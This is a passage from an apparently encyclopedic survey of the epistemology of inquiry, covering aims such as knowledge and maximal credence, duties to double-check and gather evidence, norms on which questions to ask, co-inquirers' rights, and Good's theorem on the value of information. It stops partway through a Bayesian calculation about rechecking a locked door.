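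Archer and Falbo hold that inquiry aims at improving one's epistemic position on a question. This makes sense of all four of Woodard's checkers. It also seems to let people stop before they know. Woodard doesn't have to accept that, and could say that inquirers must continue until they know and may then go further. The improvement aim is less helpful for deciding when an inquiry is complete. If Poirot finds one footprint, he has improved his position on who committed the murder, but he has hardly done what he set out to do.

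Inquiry may have no single aim. Beddor notes that Friedman has expressed doubts that it does. She can still defend the ignorance norm because her case for it rests on a clash between attitudes. David Thorstad also denies that inquiry has a constitutive aim, and Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work reports that he rejects the knowledge aim in particular. Daniel Friedman's account of inquiry as guided by intentions suggests how people could inquire without a common aim, since whether an inquiry is complete would depend on what the inquirer set out to get. Deming would then have finished one inquiry when she locked the door and begun a more demanding one when she turned back.

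### Aiming at the most valuable credence

Beddor holds that inquiry still has a single aim, but one more demanding than knowledge, which is to make one's credence in the answer to a question as epistemically valuable as possible. A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

The argument rests partly on cases. In one, a scientist named Mia knows from her own experiments that a drug makes mice hyperactive, but she isn't certain, because a confounding factor might explain her results. A researcher elsewhere sends her the data from the most comprehensive study so far. Mia wants to settle the matter and has good reason to look at the data. If inquiry aimed at knowledge, she would already have achieved its aim. Beddor also gave 100 people a version of Tess's story in an online survey, and 90% said that she should check the date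 "to make sure", not that checking was pointless because she already knew. The result is some evidence that checking what one knows seems sensible, but it doesn't show why, since Tess was about to take a test and respondents may have been thinking about her grade.

The rest of the argument is theoretical. Beddor relies on three principles:

- The higher a person's credence in a truth, the more accurate it is.
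- A credence that isn't as accurate as possible isn't as valuable as possible.
- Inquiry aims at the most valuable credence.

If Tess knows the date with a credence of 0.96, her credence could be more accurate, so she hasn't yet achieved the aim of her inquiry. Someone who thinks inquiry aims at knowledge will reject the third principle. Beddor replies that people find the knowledge aim attractive because they regard knowledge as epistemically valuable, so they already rely on something like that principle.

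The argument doesn't depend on any particular measure of accuracy, but a common one, the quadratic or Brier penalty, shows how it works. If a person has credence p in a proposition, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the proposition is true and p² if it is false. By the person's own lights, the first has probability p and the second has probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

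Woodard supposes that Sam's credence that he packed the sriracha is 0.90 and that this is enough for knowledge. His expected inaccuracy is 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09. If he looks in the bag and his credence rises to 0.98, his expected inaccuracy falls to 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Checking has reduced it by more than three-quarters, even though he already knew he had packed the sriracha.

Sam can't get the same benefit by talking himself into greater confidence. Given his present credence of 0.90, raising it to 0.98 without new evidence has an expected penalty of about 0.096, which is worse than the 0.09 he expects if he leaves it unchanged. But he can expect to benefit from gathering evidence, even before he knows what it will be. Suppose a quick feel through the bag would leave him with a credence of either 0.98 or 0.10. These must average out to his present 0.90, so he must give the first outcome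 a probability of 10/11. His expected penalty after the check is then about 0.026. Graham Oddie proved a general result of this kind in 1997. Under certain assumptions, a person never expects to do worse epistemically by gathering evidence and updating on it, and expects to do better if it might change their credence.

This gives Sam and Tess a reason to check but doesn't oblige them to. Tess could spend her five minutes reading about the Second Punic War, and might learn more that way. Beddor's view therefore doesn't require anyone to keep looking until they are certain. It implies that most inquiries stop short of their aim, because people have other things to do or to find out.

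A defender of knowledge could agree that certainty is better but say that knowledge is good enough. Beddor considers this the most promising way to reconcile the knowledge aim with cases like Tess's, but raises a problem for it with another example. An all-knowing librarian offers Eva two books, equally quick and pleasant to read. The first would give her knowledge of the answers to her questions, and the second would give her the same answers with complete certainty. If knowledge is good enough, Eva may choose either, but it seems perverse to choose the first. This shows that certainty is worth having when it takes no extra time or effort, but not that Eva's inquiry would be unfinished without it. A free upgrade is also worth taking, even though an ordinary ticket would get the traveller to the destination.

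People may also worry that an aim requiring credence 1 can't be achieved. Beddor points out that people often say they are absolutely certain of ordinary facts, and sees no more reason to dismiss these remarks than to dismiss everyday claims to knowledge.

### When a person has a duty to check

Woodard argues mainly that people who know something *may* double-check it, while Palmira argues that in some situations they *must*. Suppose Andrea adds up the prices of a meal in her head and correctly concludes that the bill is $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that probably impairs her arithmetic. The pill hasn't worked, but she can't tell. Her evidence about the prices is as good as before, but she now also has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she has handled the rest of her evidence.

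According to Palmira, Andrea ought to double-check. She could use a calculator, ask the manager, or find out whether the pill has had any effect. Such pills normally work, and if this one had, checking would have revealed her mistake. Checking is therefore a reliable way for someone in her position to reach knowledge.

Palmira then argues that she may not keep her belief in the meantime:

1. Andrea ought to double-check whether the bill is $45.
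2. If she ought to double-check it, she ought not to treat the question as settled.
3. If she may keep her belief, she may treat the question as settled.
4. So she may not keep her belief.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. In Palmira's sense, to treat a question as settled is to refrain from inquiring into it. Someone who doesn't care about football and learns the result of a match from a reliable friend, in Palmira's example, may believe it and ignore the highlights. But this shows only that a justified belief usually permits a person to leave a question alone. Secret services that justifiably believe that another country is about to launch a nuclear attack ought to investigate further. Palmira says that this duty is practical, whereas the third step is about what is epistemically permissible. Someone who thinks that the surgeon may keep believing while she consults the notes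 could accept that reply and still doubt that Andrea's case is so different.

A duty to check again raises the threat of endless rechecking. Suppose fifty independent sources tell Andrea about the pill, one after another, and she checks the bill each time. Palmira thinks Andrea differs from the person at the stove because she gets a new warning before each check. And each time the bill turns out to be $45, Andrea gains evidence that she is reliable about it. Eventually this evidence makes a further warning too weak to require another check.

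Palmira's book *The rational inquirer* (2025) extends the duty to double-check to cases of disagreement. Suppose nobody mentions a pill, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic adds up the same prices and gets $43. The disagreement is higher-order evidence for both of them, because at least one must have made a mistake. On Palmira's account, both have the duty and neither may simply keep their belief, but they don't have to become neutral. Andrea may keep $45 as a *hypothesis*, an attitude that leans towards an answer and guides her inquiry without committing her to its truth. She might begin by looking for an item that her friend left out, while the friend looks for one that Andrea counted twice.

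Palmira, in *Rational Hypothesis*, argues that letting one's view direct an inquiry in this way can benefit individuals and groups, even when the evidence doesn't support believing that view. For example, a research field may do better if rival teams each pursue their own theory than if everyone becomes undecided.

Weatherson agrees that disagreement gives people a reason to double-check, and adds that they should use a different method. People easily miss faults in their own thinking because they know it so well, and repeating the same reasoning would probably reproduce any flaw in it. But he denies that disagreement with someone who has the same evidence is a reason to reject a well-formed belief. On his view, Andrea can go on believing that the bill is $45 while she gets out her calculator. If she had already confirmed the total by a second method before her friend spoke up, she would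 typically not need to check again and could just show her friend the working.

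## When a person ought to be asking a question

Apart from the duty to double-check, the norms discussed so far forbid people to ask certain questions. Whitcomb and Millson call such norms "norms of restriction". They argue that there are also "norms of expansion", which require a person to wonder about something under certain conditions.

Their argument starts with a dialogue between Authades, whose name means "obstinate one", and Zetegetes, "leader of an inquiry". Authades wonders who wrote the *Republic*. Zetegetes tells him that the same person wrote the *Meno*. Authades believes this and even says he knows it. He also accepts that, given what he knows, any answer about who wrote the *Meno* would tell him who wrote the *Republic*. But he doesn't care who wrote the *Meno* and refuses to wonder about it.

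Authades seems irrational, but no norm of restriction explains why. He could correct his mistake by wondering about the *Meno* too, while leaving the rest of his attitudes as they are. If his mistake were wondering about something he shouldn't, he could correct it only by dropping that question or by changing whatever made it a bad one to ask.

### When one question resolves another

Whitcomb and Millson explain the mistake with a relation from inferential erotetic logic, the field that also supplied the notion of an evoked question. Let Q₁ be the question a person is asking and Q₂ some other question. Q₂ resolves Q₁, given what the person knows, if and only if:

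1. given what they know, Q₂ has a true direct answer if Q₁ does;
2. given what they know, every direct answer to Q₂ entails a direct answer to Q₁;
3. what they know does not already entail a direct answer to Q₁.

For Authades, "Who wrote the *Meno*?" resolves "Who wrote the *Republic*?" He knows that one person wrote both, but he doesn't yet know who. So if the question about the *Republic* has a true answer, so does the one about the *Meno*. From "Plato wrote the *Meno*" he could infer that Plato wrote the *Republic*, and the same goes for any other name.

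According to the resolution norm, it is irrational to wonder about Q₁ without wondering about Q₂ if Q₂ resolves Q₁ given what one knows. The norm has wide scope, so Authades could also comply by losing interest in the *Republic*.

Whitcomb and Millson compare Authades to someone who knows that Plato wrote the *Republic*, knows that the same person wrote the *Meno*, and remains agnostic about whether Plato wrote the *Meno*. Both people lack an attitude that their other attitudes call for. But the agnostic already has conclusive grounds for the missing belief, whereas Authades has a reason to ask about the *Meno* only because he wants to know about the *Republic*. His mistake therefore looks more like wanting an end and ignoring an obvious means to it, which is one of the diagnoses Whitcomb and Millson leave open. They also allow that "incurious" might describe it better than "irrational".

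### The vaccine exemption and the phone book

The resolution norm requires too much. Suppose there is an epidemic, and a teacher wonders whether a student, James, may come to office hours. The teacher knows that James may come if and only if he is vaccinated or has an exemption, but doesn't know whether he is either. The norm requires the teacher to wonder whether James is vaccinated and whether he is exempt. That is a sensible demand, because each of the four possible answers would settle whether he may come:

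| Answer | May James come? | Once the teacher learns that he is not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated and exempt | Yes | Ruled out |
| Vaccinated but not exempt | Yes | Still possible |
| Exempt but not vaccinated | Yes | Ruled out |
| Neither | No | Still possible |

Now the teacher learns that James is not exempt. The four-answer question still resolves the original one, so the norm still requires the teacher to wonder whether James is vaccinated *and whether he is exempt*. But the teacher already knows that he isn't exempt and only needs to ask whether he is vaccinated.

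The other failure involves irrelevant additions to a question. Suppose Authades doesn't know the 104th digit in the phone book. Every answer to "Who wrote the *Republic*, and what is the 104th digit in the phone book?" includes an answer to "Who wrote the *Republic*?" The combined question therefore resolves the one he is asking, so the norm requires him to wonder about the combined question.

Whitcomb and Millson repair the first failure by adding a condition. Q₂ *fully* resolves Q₁ if it resolves Q₁ and the person's knowledge doesn't rule out any of Q₂'s direct answers. A norm based on full resolution still requires the teacher to wonder whether James is vaccinated, but it no longer requires the teacher to ask about the exemption, because the teacher's knowledge rules out two of the four answers. The added condition doesn't fix the phone book case, since Authades hasn't ruled out any of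 the digits.

To deal with irrelevant additions, Whitcomb and Millson define weakening a question as replacing at least one of its direct answers with a proposition that is less informative, given what the person knows. Suppose someone wonders whether Jerry has any malevolent friends, and knows that Jerry's only friend is Tom. They could ask whether Tom is malevolent, or they could ask both whether Tom is malevolent and whether Jerry's enemy Susan is. Either question would settle the matter, but the second would still settle it if weakened by deleting everything about Susan. Q₂ *minimally* resolves Q₁ if it fully resolves Q₁ and no weakening of Q₂ does so. A norm based on minimal resolution requires the person to wonder about Tom but not about Tom and Susan. It also lets Authades ignore the phone book, since "Aristotle wrote the *Republic* and the digit is 7" contains more information than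 he needs.

This success has a serious drawback, because the minimal norm can require people to ask only what is, for them, practically the same question in other words. Suppose some direct answer to Q₂ is stronger than the answer to Q₁ that it entails. Replacing it with that answer to Q₁ would produce a weaker question that still fully resolves Q₁. So Q₂ minimally resolves Q₁ only if each answer to Q₂ is equivalent, given what the person knows, to an answer to Q₁. Authades's two questions are related in this way, but the teacher's are not. Before the teacher learns anything about the exemption, "vaccinated and exempt" is stronger than necessary, because being vaccinated would be enough. The minimal norm thus permits a teacher to wonder whether James may come while having no interest in whether he is vaccinated or exempt, although Whitcomb and Millson had welcomed the original norm's result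 in this case. It also doesn't rule out wondering whether Joe or Ali went to the party but not whether Joe did or whether Ali did, a combination that Jane Friedman found odd.

Even the verdict on Authades depends on what he already knows. Full and minimal resolution both require that he hasn't ruled out any direct answer to the question about the *Meno*. If "Aristotle wrote the *Meno*" is a direct answer and he knows it's false, neither repaired norm requires him to ask that question. They could still require him to ask a narrower one about the remaining candidates.

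The minimal norm also fails to rule out some irrelevant additions. Suppose Authades knows that snow is white, and someone replaces the answer "Plato wrote the *Republic*" with "Plato wrote the *Republic* and snow is white". Given what he knows, the two answers are equivalent, so removing the clause about snow doesn't count as weakening the question. The norm therefore requires him to wonder about this strange question too. Whitcomb and Millson leave this type of case for future work.

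### From the rain to the grains of sand

All three norms apply only when every answer to Q₂ would settle Q₁, but many useful questions merely narrow the options. If a detective has five suspects and knows that two are left-handed, it makes sense to wonder whether the murderer was left-handed, since either answer would shorten the list.

A broader relation covers such cases. Q₂ *helps resolve* Q₁ if the first condition on resolution holds and every direct answer to Q₂ entails at least a partial answer to Q₁, given what the person knows. Logicians in this field have studied this relation more than any other, so it is a natural basis for a norm: it is irrational to wonder about Q₁ but not about Q₂ when Q₂ helps resolve Q₁. Whitcomb and Millson show that the result is absurd:

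1. Someone wonders whether it is raining. A complete answer to "What are all the facts?" would include whether it is raining, so that question helps resolve theirs. They must therefore wonder what all the facts are.
2. Either answer to "Is the number of grains of sand even?" rules out many complete descriptions of the world. If the number is even, for instance, every description on which it is odd is false. So the question about the sand helps resolve the question about all the facts, and the person must wonder about the sand too.

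The person must either stop wondering whether it is raining or start wondering whether the number of grains of sand is even. The same reasoning applies to countless other trivial questions, such as how many beige things crossed Poland's border a prime number of times in 1981, so people would have to wonder about either nothing or practically everything. Requiring that the person's knowledge leave the questions open doesn't help, because the argument still works with a slightly smaller question about all the facts that the person's knowledge doesn't settle.

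The chain fails because "helps resolve" is not transitive. Answering the question about the sand helps resolve what all the facts are, and answering that helps resolve whether it is raining, but knowing about the sand does not help anyone find out whether it is raining. Whitcomb and Millson prove that resolution, full resolution and minimal resolution are all transitive, so a chain built from any one of them can lead only to questions whose answers would settle the original one. They conjecture that none of the corresponding norms leads to the dilemma. But the original resolution norm still allows the first step, so it requires anyone who wonders whether it is raining to wonder what all the facts are. This is the phone-book problem at its largest scale, and only the minimal norm removes it.

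Nobody has yet found a norm that requires the detective to ask about left-handedness without also requiring everyone to ask about sand. Whitcomb and Millson suggest looking for a minimal version of "helps resolve", but they don't know what it would say or whether it would avoid the dilemma. Another option is to replace classical entailment with a stricter logic that requires premises to be relevant to conclusions. But logic alone may not be enough, because entailment doesn't measure how much an answer would help. Answering the question about left-handedness would eliminate a useful share of the detective's options, while answering the question about sand would make hardly any practical difference to someone trying to learn all the facts.

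### Duties to gather evidence

Authades can satisfy the resolution norm by forgetting about Plato, and someone who never wonders about anything cannot break it. A duty to gather evidence would be harder to escape, because it could apply to people who have closed a question or never opened it.

According to Flores and Woodard's *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering* (2023), Hall and Johnson argued in 1998 that people have a duty to gather evidence because they have a more basic epistemic duty to believe truths, and getting evidence is how they find out what is true. Flores and Woodard find the basic duty implausibly strong. Nobody can believe every truth, and some truths are too complex for anyone to grasp. Others would become false if anyone believed them, such as "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining." Evidentialists would also reject the basic duty, since a person's evidence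 sometimes supports something false. The argument is more plausible if it starts from a more modest duty like Chisholm's, to try to believe the truth about whatever one is considering, but then it no longer requires people to look into anything they haven't considered.

Flores and Woodard start instead from how people criticise one another. They argue that if there is a legitimate practice of criticising people *epistemically* for how they do something, there are probably epistemic norms for doing it. Following Antti Kauppinen and Cameron Boult, they identify this kind of criticism by its characteristic sanction, a loss of trust in what the person believes. Someone who catches a friend lying may blame the friend morally without thinking them any worse at forming beliefs. But if the friend ignores obvious evidence, it makes sense to rely less on their opinions.

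People impose the same sanction for poor evidence-gathering. Claire gets all her nutrition news from one website, Guup, which often promotes fad diets. When it recommends a tablespoon of coconut oil in coffee, she believes it without looking anywhere else. In the story the advice happens to have scientific support, but people who learn where Claire got it will trust her less about nutrition. Gabe announces that there are 10% fewer jobs in finance than last year because he read it in an old magazine and didn't check the date. Larry, a chemistry student, thinks that electrons circle the nucleus like marbles on a track because he looked at the pictures in his textbook and skipped the text that corrects them.

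An evidentialist could reply that these people have misjudged their evidence. Gabe should know that magazines in waiting rooms are often out of date, and Larry should know that textbook diagrams simplify. Claire's website gave her no good evidence for its advice. Flores and Woodard answer that we would criticise such people even if their evidence contained no warning. Someone who has spent years hearing news only from a few like-minded sources may have no idea what else is available, and may believe just what their evidence supports, but they would still need better sources. This is a better example for Flores and Woodard than Gabe or Larry, because the person's fault, if there is one, cannot lie in how they handle their evidence.

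Loss of trust is less clearly a sign of fault. People also put less trust in the eyesight of a witness who has lost their glasses, although the witness has broken no norm. Flores and Woodard say that losing trust counts as criticism only when it comes with a judgment that the person is to blame or has damaged the relationship. This excludes the witness, but the argument then depends on whether people blame the person with the narrow sources, and not just on whether they discount that person's opinions. A critic may think that someone who had no way of knowing better is unlucky rather than to blame.

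The argument does have the advantage of separating epistemic criticism from moral criticism. An accomplished gossip may be morally wrong to pry into the neighbours' lives, yet anyone who wants to know about the neighbours will trust the gossip over a more discreet person. The argument also gives a sensible answer to the worry that epistemic duties would cover everything that affects thinking. Suppose Hank skips breakfast and lunch, then hands a colleague a page of detailed measurements. The colleague may well doubt them, but would have no complaint if Hank had asked someone to check the figures. Hank's fault is in how he inquired, so there need be no epistemic norm about skipping meals.

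### Whether only beliefs can be at fault

Opponents of epistemic duties to inquire hold that epistemology assesses only states of mind, chiefly beliefs. On this view, a person can be epistemically at fault for believing something on poor evidence, but failing to get more evidence is at most imprudent or immoral. Thomas Kelly argues that a person's reasons to run an experiment depend on their goals, but what they should believe given the results does not. Brian Hedden points out that nobody is rationally required to spend the rest of their life reading Wikipedia. Stewart Cohen thinks that people who add a requirement to seek evidence confuse rationality with curiosity.

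Richard Feldman, whose evidentialism came up at the start, illustrates the view with a story recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A professor is taking his wife to see *Star Wars, Episode 68*. He remembers from yesterday's paper that it was showing at eight, and films usually start at the same time each day, so he believes it starts at eight today. He has today's paper in his hand but doesn't look at it. The film started at half past seven, the time listed in today's paper. His wife says he wasn't justified in believing it started at eight. Feldman disagrees, because during the drive the professor believed what his evidence supported. Feldman treats whether he should have got more evidence as a different question.

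Feldman is right that there are two questions here, but this doesn't show that only one of them is epistemic. Flores and Woodard note that someone can accept that people ought to believe what their evidence supports and still hold that they ought to gather evidence. To exclude the second duty, one must also claim that there are no other epistemic norms. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps Feldman's account of justification and adds a limited epistemic duty to acquire evidence. On this view, the professor could be justified in his belief but irresponsible in how he came by it. McGrath, in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, similarly defends evidentialism by distinguishing epistemic justification from epistemic obligation.

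Flores and Woodard also doubt that there is a deep difference between responding to evidence and gathering it. Drawing the right conclusion from a large body of information can be hard, while gathering evidence may only require opening one's eyes. People can also be wrong about what is in their own minds while knowing that they could check a second newspaper. The professor's story fits this argument, since it is hard to believe that it matters so much whether the listings are in his memory or in his hand.

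McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that evidentialists are already committed to some duties to inquire. Evidentialists say that people ought to believe well, which means having beliefs that fit their evidence and are based on it. When the evidence is complex, nobody can do this without reflecting on it. McWilliams calls this reflection a *constitutive* means because it is part of forming a well-founded belief rather than just preparation for it. Reflecting is sometimes also a way of gathering more evidence, which makes it a form of inquiry. So if people have an epistemic duty to believe well, they sometimes have an epistemic duty to inquire.

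In one of Feldman's own examples, a beginner in logic has learned the rules for telling valid arguments from invalid ones. She correctly believes that a particular argument is valid, but cannot see how the rules show this. The rules and the argument together guarantee that she is right, yet she doesn't seem justified. To become justified, she has to work through the steps, and in doing so she learns other things, such as that a certain line follows from the two above it.

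An evidentialist could avoid McWilliams's conclusion by saying that the student had all this evidence from the start, or that she may believe what her current evidence supports without seeking more. McWilliams examines the accounts of having evidence given by Feldman, Kevin McCain and Scott Stapleford, who all deny that there are epistemic duties to inquire. She argues that each must either accept her conclusion or adopt a view of having evidence that makes his theory of justification implausible.

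The conclusion is modest because it concerns evidence that the person in some sense already has. The logic student might be obliged to work through the proof, but Claire wouldn't be obliged to visit another website. *Bound by the Evidence* defends the moderate position that people have an epistemic obligation to reflect on their evidence, but never an epistemic duty to believe any particular proposition. McGrath (2025), in *We have positive epistemic duties*, disagrees with the second part and holds that people sometimes ought to believe particular propositions because of the evidence available to them.

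Any positive duty of this kind has to avoid demanding too much. Mark Nelson argued that there are no positive epistemic duties, because even a single experience supports infinitely many beliefs and nobody could have a duty to form them all. Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, accepts that this casts doubt on duties to form particular beliefs, but denies that it casts doubt on positive epistemic duties in general. He models them on Kant's imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which requires people to help but lets them choose whom and when. Flores and Woodard apply the same idea to gathering evidence. They suggest that people may have a general duty to gather enough evidence on the topics they have views about, and that more important duties can override it. That would answer Hedden's point about Wikipedia, but it also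 makes the duty hard to enforce in a given case, since Claire could say that she is being careful about something else.

### What co-inquirers owe one another

A person may also have to look into something, or let someone else do so, because they are inquiring with others. In *Zetetic Rights and Wrong(ing)s*, Daniel Friedman (2025) imagines two scientists, Emmanuelle and Jennifer, whose teams are working together on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They want to know whether they can create a single piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to the right place to cut. After some sketches with a junior colleague, Jennifer concludes that they can, by joining two smaller pieces. Without asking Emmanuelle, she immediately orders supplies, has the plan written up as a lab procedure and starts on the patents. Even if Jennifer is right, Emmanuelle can fairly complain that they were supposed to be working this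 out together.

Daniel Friedman describes group inquiry as an activity in which people share an intention to answer a question, and argues that it gives each participant three rights against the others:

- a right to aid, meaning help from the others in pursuing the answer;
- a right to avoid impediment, meaning that the others must not needlessly obstruct one's contributions;
- a right to influence, meaning a real opportunity to offer evidence and ideas and to help decide how the inquiry proceeds.

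The argument for these rights uses Joseph Raz's theory that a person has a right when some interest of theirs is reason enough to place others under a duty. It takes its account of the relevant interest from Miranda Fricker, who holds that people have a basic need to be able to contribute to the common stock of knowledge. To do this, a person must be able to produce something worth contributing, and others must be willing to take it seriously. Fricker connects this capability with free speech and protection from domination, since people cannot effectively object to how others treat them if nobody listens. Outside a shared project, one may ignore a stranger's opinions because the stranger is annoying. Daniel Friedman thinks that co-inquirers may not do this to each other, because their activity consists of exchanging evidence and ideas.

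The right to influence extends to practical matters, such as which of two machines to buy for an experiment. It entitles people to a say in the decision but not to the outcome they want, and they can waive parts of it. Someone who joins a Nobel laureate's lab accepts that the laureate will choose most of the experiments.

If Jennifer's answer is correct, it may be unclear how she has harmed Emmanuelle, who also wanted the correct answer. Daniel Friedman replies, following Joseph Bowen, that rights protect people against what could easily have happened as well as what did, and researchers who ignore their partners could easily have missed something important. A simpler reply may be that, if people have an interest in contributing, Jennifer has set back that interest whether or not she got the answer right.

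Inquiry could be very slow if people had to consult everyone. Daniel Friedman explains that shared expectations determine when people need to check with each other, and that these expectations vary by setting. When two friends are looking for the right subway platform and one reads the answer off a sign, the other has no complaint. In a laboratory, a weekly meeting might be enough.

Violations of these rights often overlap with what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to give a speaker too little credit. In *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, for example, Herbert Greenleaf dismisses Marge Sherwood's evidence about a murder as female intuition. If the two are trying to solve the murder together, he also violates her right to influence. But Jennifer can wrong Emmanuelle without being prejudiced against her, just by not thinking to ask, so training people to recognise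 their prejudices would not prevent every wrong of this kind. The right to aid goes further, requiring co-inquirers to help each other contribute as well as not to obstruct each other.

These duties last only as long as the partnership. If a co-inquirer is hopelessly careless and won't take a smaller role, Daniel Friedman recommends ending the joint inquiry. He compares this to divorce, which ends the rights of marriage without violating them. Taken too simply, this would let Jennifer end the partnership an hour before her decisive sketch and owe Emmanuelle nothing. But people who divorce still have claims on what they built together, which suggests that Emmanuelle would too.

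## Which questions to investigate and when to stop looking

People who owe nothing to a co-inquirer still have to decide what to look into. They have far more open questions than they can work on, and Friedman describes the result as a bottleneck at point B on the timeline, where active inquiry starts. They can rank the questions by curiosity, need, the value of the answer, the chance of getting it or the difficulty of the work, but these rankings often differ. Someone may be most curious about whether there is life on other planets, most likely to find out where a bill has gone, and most in need of knowing whether the front door is locked. Decision theory is one way to combine the rankings.

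### The value of free evidence

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats the choice to inquire like any other choice under uncertainty. A person should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To value evidence, Pettigrew uses an idea from a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, that the practical value of a person's credences is the value of the choice those credences lead them to make. Looking at a weather forecast is useful, for example, because it may get someone to take an umbrella on a wet day.

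According to the best-known result in this area, if evidence is free, the expected utility of looking at it and then acting is at least as great as that of acting now. The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Hosiasson had already proved it, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

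Suppose a person must choose an act *a*, the world is in one of several states *s*, and an observation would have one of several results *e*. P stands for the person's probabilities and U(a, s) for the utility of doing *a* in state *s*.

- Acting now is worth maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).
- Looking first is worth Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

The theorem says that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. The proof takes three steps:

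1. Let *b* be the best act now. Its expected utility now is the average of the expected utilities it would have after each result: Σₛ P(s) U(b, s) = Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) U(b, s).
2. After any result, the person can still choose *b*. So the best act at that point is at least as good as *b*: maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | e) U(b, s).
3. Multiply both sides by P(e) and add up over all the results. The left side is now the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of acting now.

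Looking first is strictly better if there is some chance of a result after which *b* would no longer be the best act.

One of Pettigrew's examples shows what the theorem does and doesn't promise. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely, and is deciding whether to go out:

| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay indoors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Going out has an expected utility of 7, so they would stay in and get 8. Now suppose they can find out for free whether it is raining. If it is, they will stay in and get 8. If it isn't, they will go out, with an expected utility of 10. Looking first therefore has an expected utility of (1/3 × 8) + (2/3 × 10), or about 9.3. But if it is windy, the true evidence that it isn't raining will mislead them into going out and getting only 6, when they would have got 8 by not looking. The theorem shows only that,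 before looking, a person should expect the benefits of looking to be at least as large as the harms.

### What the proof takes for granted

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted claim that informed decisions are always at least as good as uninformed ones "clearly false". The theorem's proof is valid, but it relies on several assumptions that can each fail.

Looking for an answer must not change the situation being investigated. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and Abbott repeatedly asks whether it still is. When they need it, Costello says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, but lighting it used it up.

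The person must also be certain that they will update their probabilities correctly on whatever they learn and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him believe the opposite of every result has no reason to look, and neither does a compulsive loser who expects to pick the worst option.

The proof also assumes that each possible result is true when it occurs and that no two of them could be true together. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If asked about the colour, its owner will say "rose or teal" when it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. Someone deciding whether to ask will later be offered a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Without asking, they would decline the bet, because its expected value is −1/3. But either reply leaves two colours, and if they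 took it at face value they would think teal 50% likely and accept. They can see in advance that asking will make them take a bad bet. Their mistake would be to consider only the content of the reply and ignore the fact that the owner gave it, since the owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. Pettigrew cites a result showing that people who take such facts into account never expect to lose by getting free evidence.

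The last assumption in Good's proof is that the state of the world is independent of what the person does. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good a sign it would be that the person performed it, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails under this theory. In his example, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected someone to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected them to also take a second box containing $1,000. Evidential theorists take only the opaque box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. If they peeked inside first, they would take both boxes whatever they saw. They refuse to peek because taking both is a sign that the million is not there.

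### Turning down evidence to avoid risk

Expected utility theory averages outcomes and ignores how widely they are spread. Lara Buchak holds that rational people may care about the spread too. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that looking for more evidence before deciding is sometimes not instrumentally rational, because the chance that the evidence will help doesn't make up for the risk that it will mislead.

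A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais makes it easier to see how this could happen. Someone holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and doesn't know its number. They may face a choice between A and B, or a choice between C and D:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| C | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| D | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C, because neither is safe and D pays far more. Suppose such a person can first find out, for free, whether their number is above 89. If it isn't, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it is, A and C each pay a certain £1m, while B and D each give ten chances in eleven of £5m. They would then be facing the same choice in both cases, so they should make it the same way:

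- If they would gamble, then looking first gives them B's payoffs in the first choice, and they prefer A.
- If they would take the certain £1m, then looking first gives them C's payoffs in the second choice, and they prefer D.

So in one of the two choices, they do better by their own standards by refusing free information. Pettigrew points out that Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows both preferences, so looking isn't always the rational choice under it.

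The information is harmful only because the person expects to act on it. Someone who could look at the number and still stick to A would lose nothing. A reader who is more confident that free evidence is worth having than that Allais's preferences are rational can treat the argument as a case against those preferences. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be epistemically commendable as well as prudent. If that is right, a defender of risk aversion can't say that refusing evidence is always an epistemic failing, even when it is prudent.

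### Going back to check the door

Gathering evidence usually involves some loss of utility, which we can subtract from the value of the evidence. For example, Deming locked her front door and is wondering whether to go back and try the handle. She thinks there is a 0.02 probability that the door is unlocked. Whether she already knows that it is locked makes no difference to the calculation. She would lose 1,000 units of utility by leaving it unlocked and 10 by going back. When she tries the handle, a locked door will always seem locked, but an unlocked one will also seem locked one time in ten.

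- If she doesn't check, her expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.
- If she checks once, and locks the door if she finds it open, her expected cost is 10 + (0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000) = 12.

So she should go back. Now suppose that the door seems locked. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it is unlocked is now

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.002.

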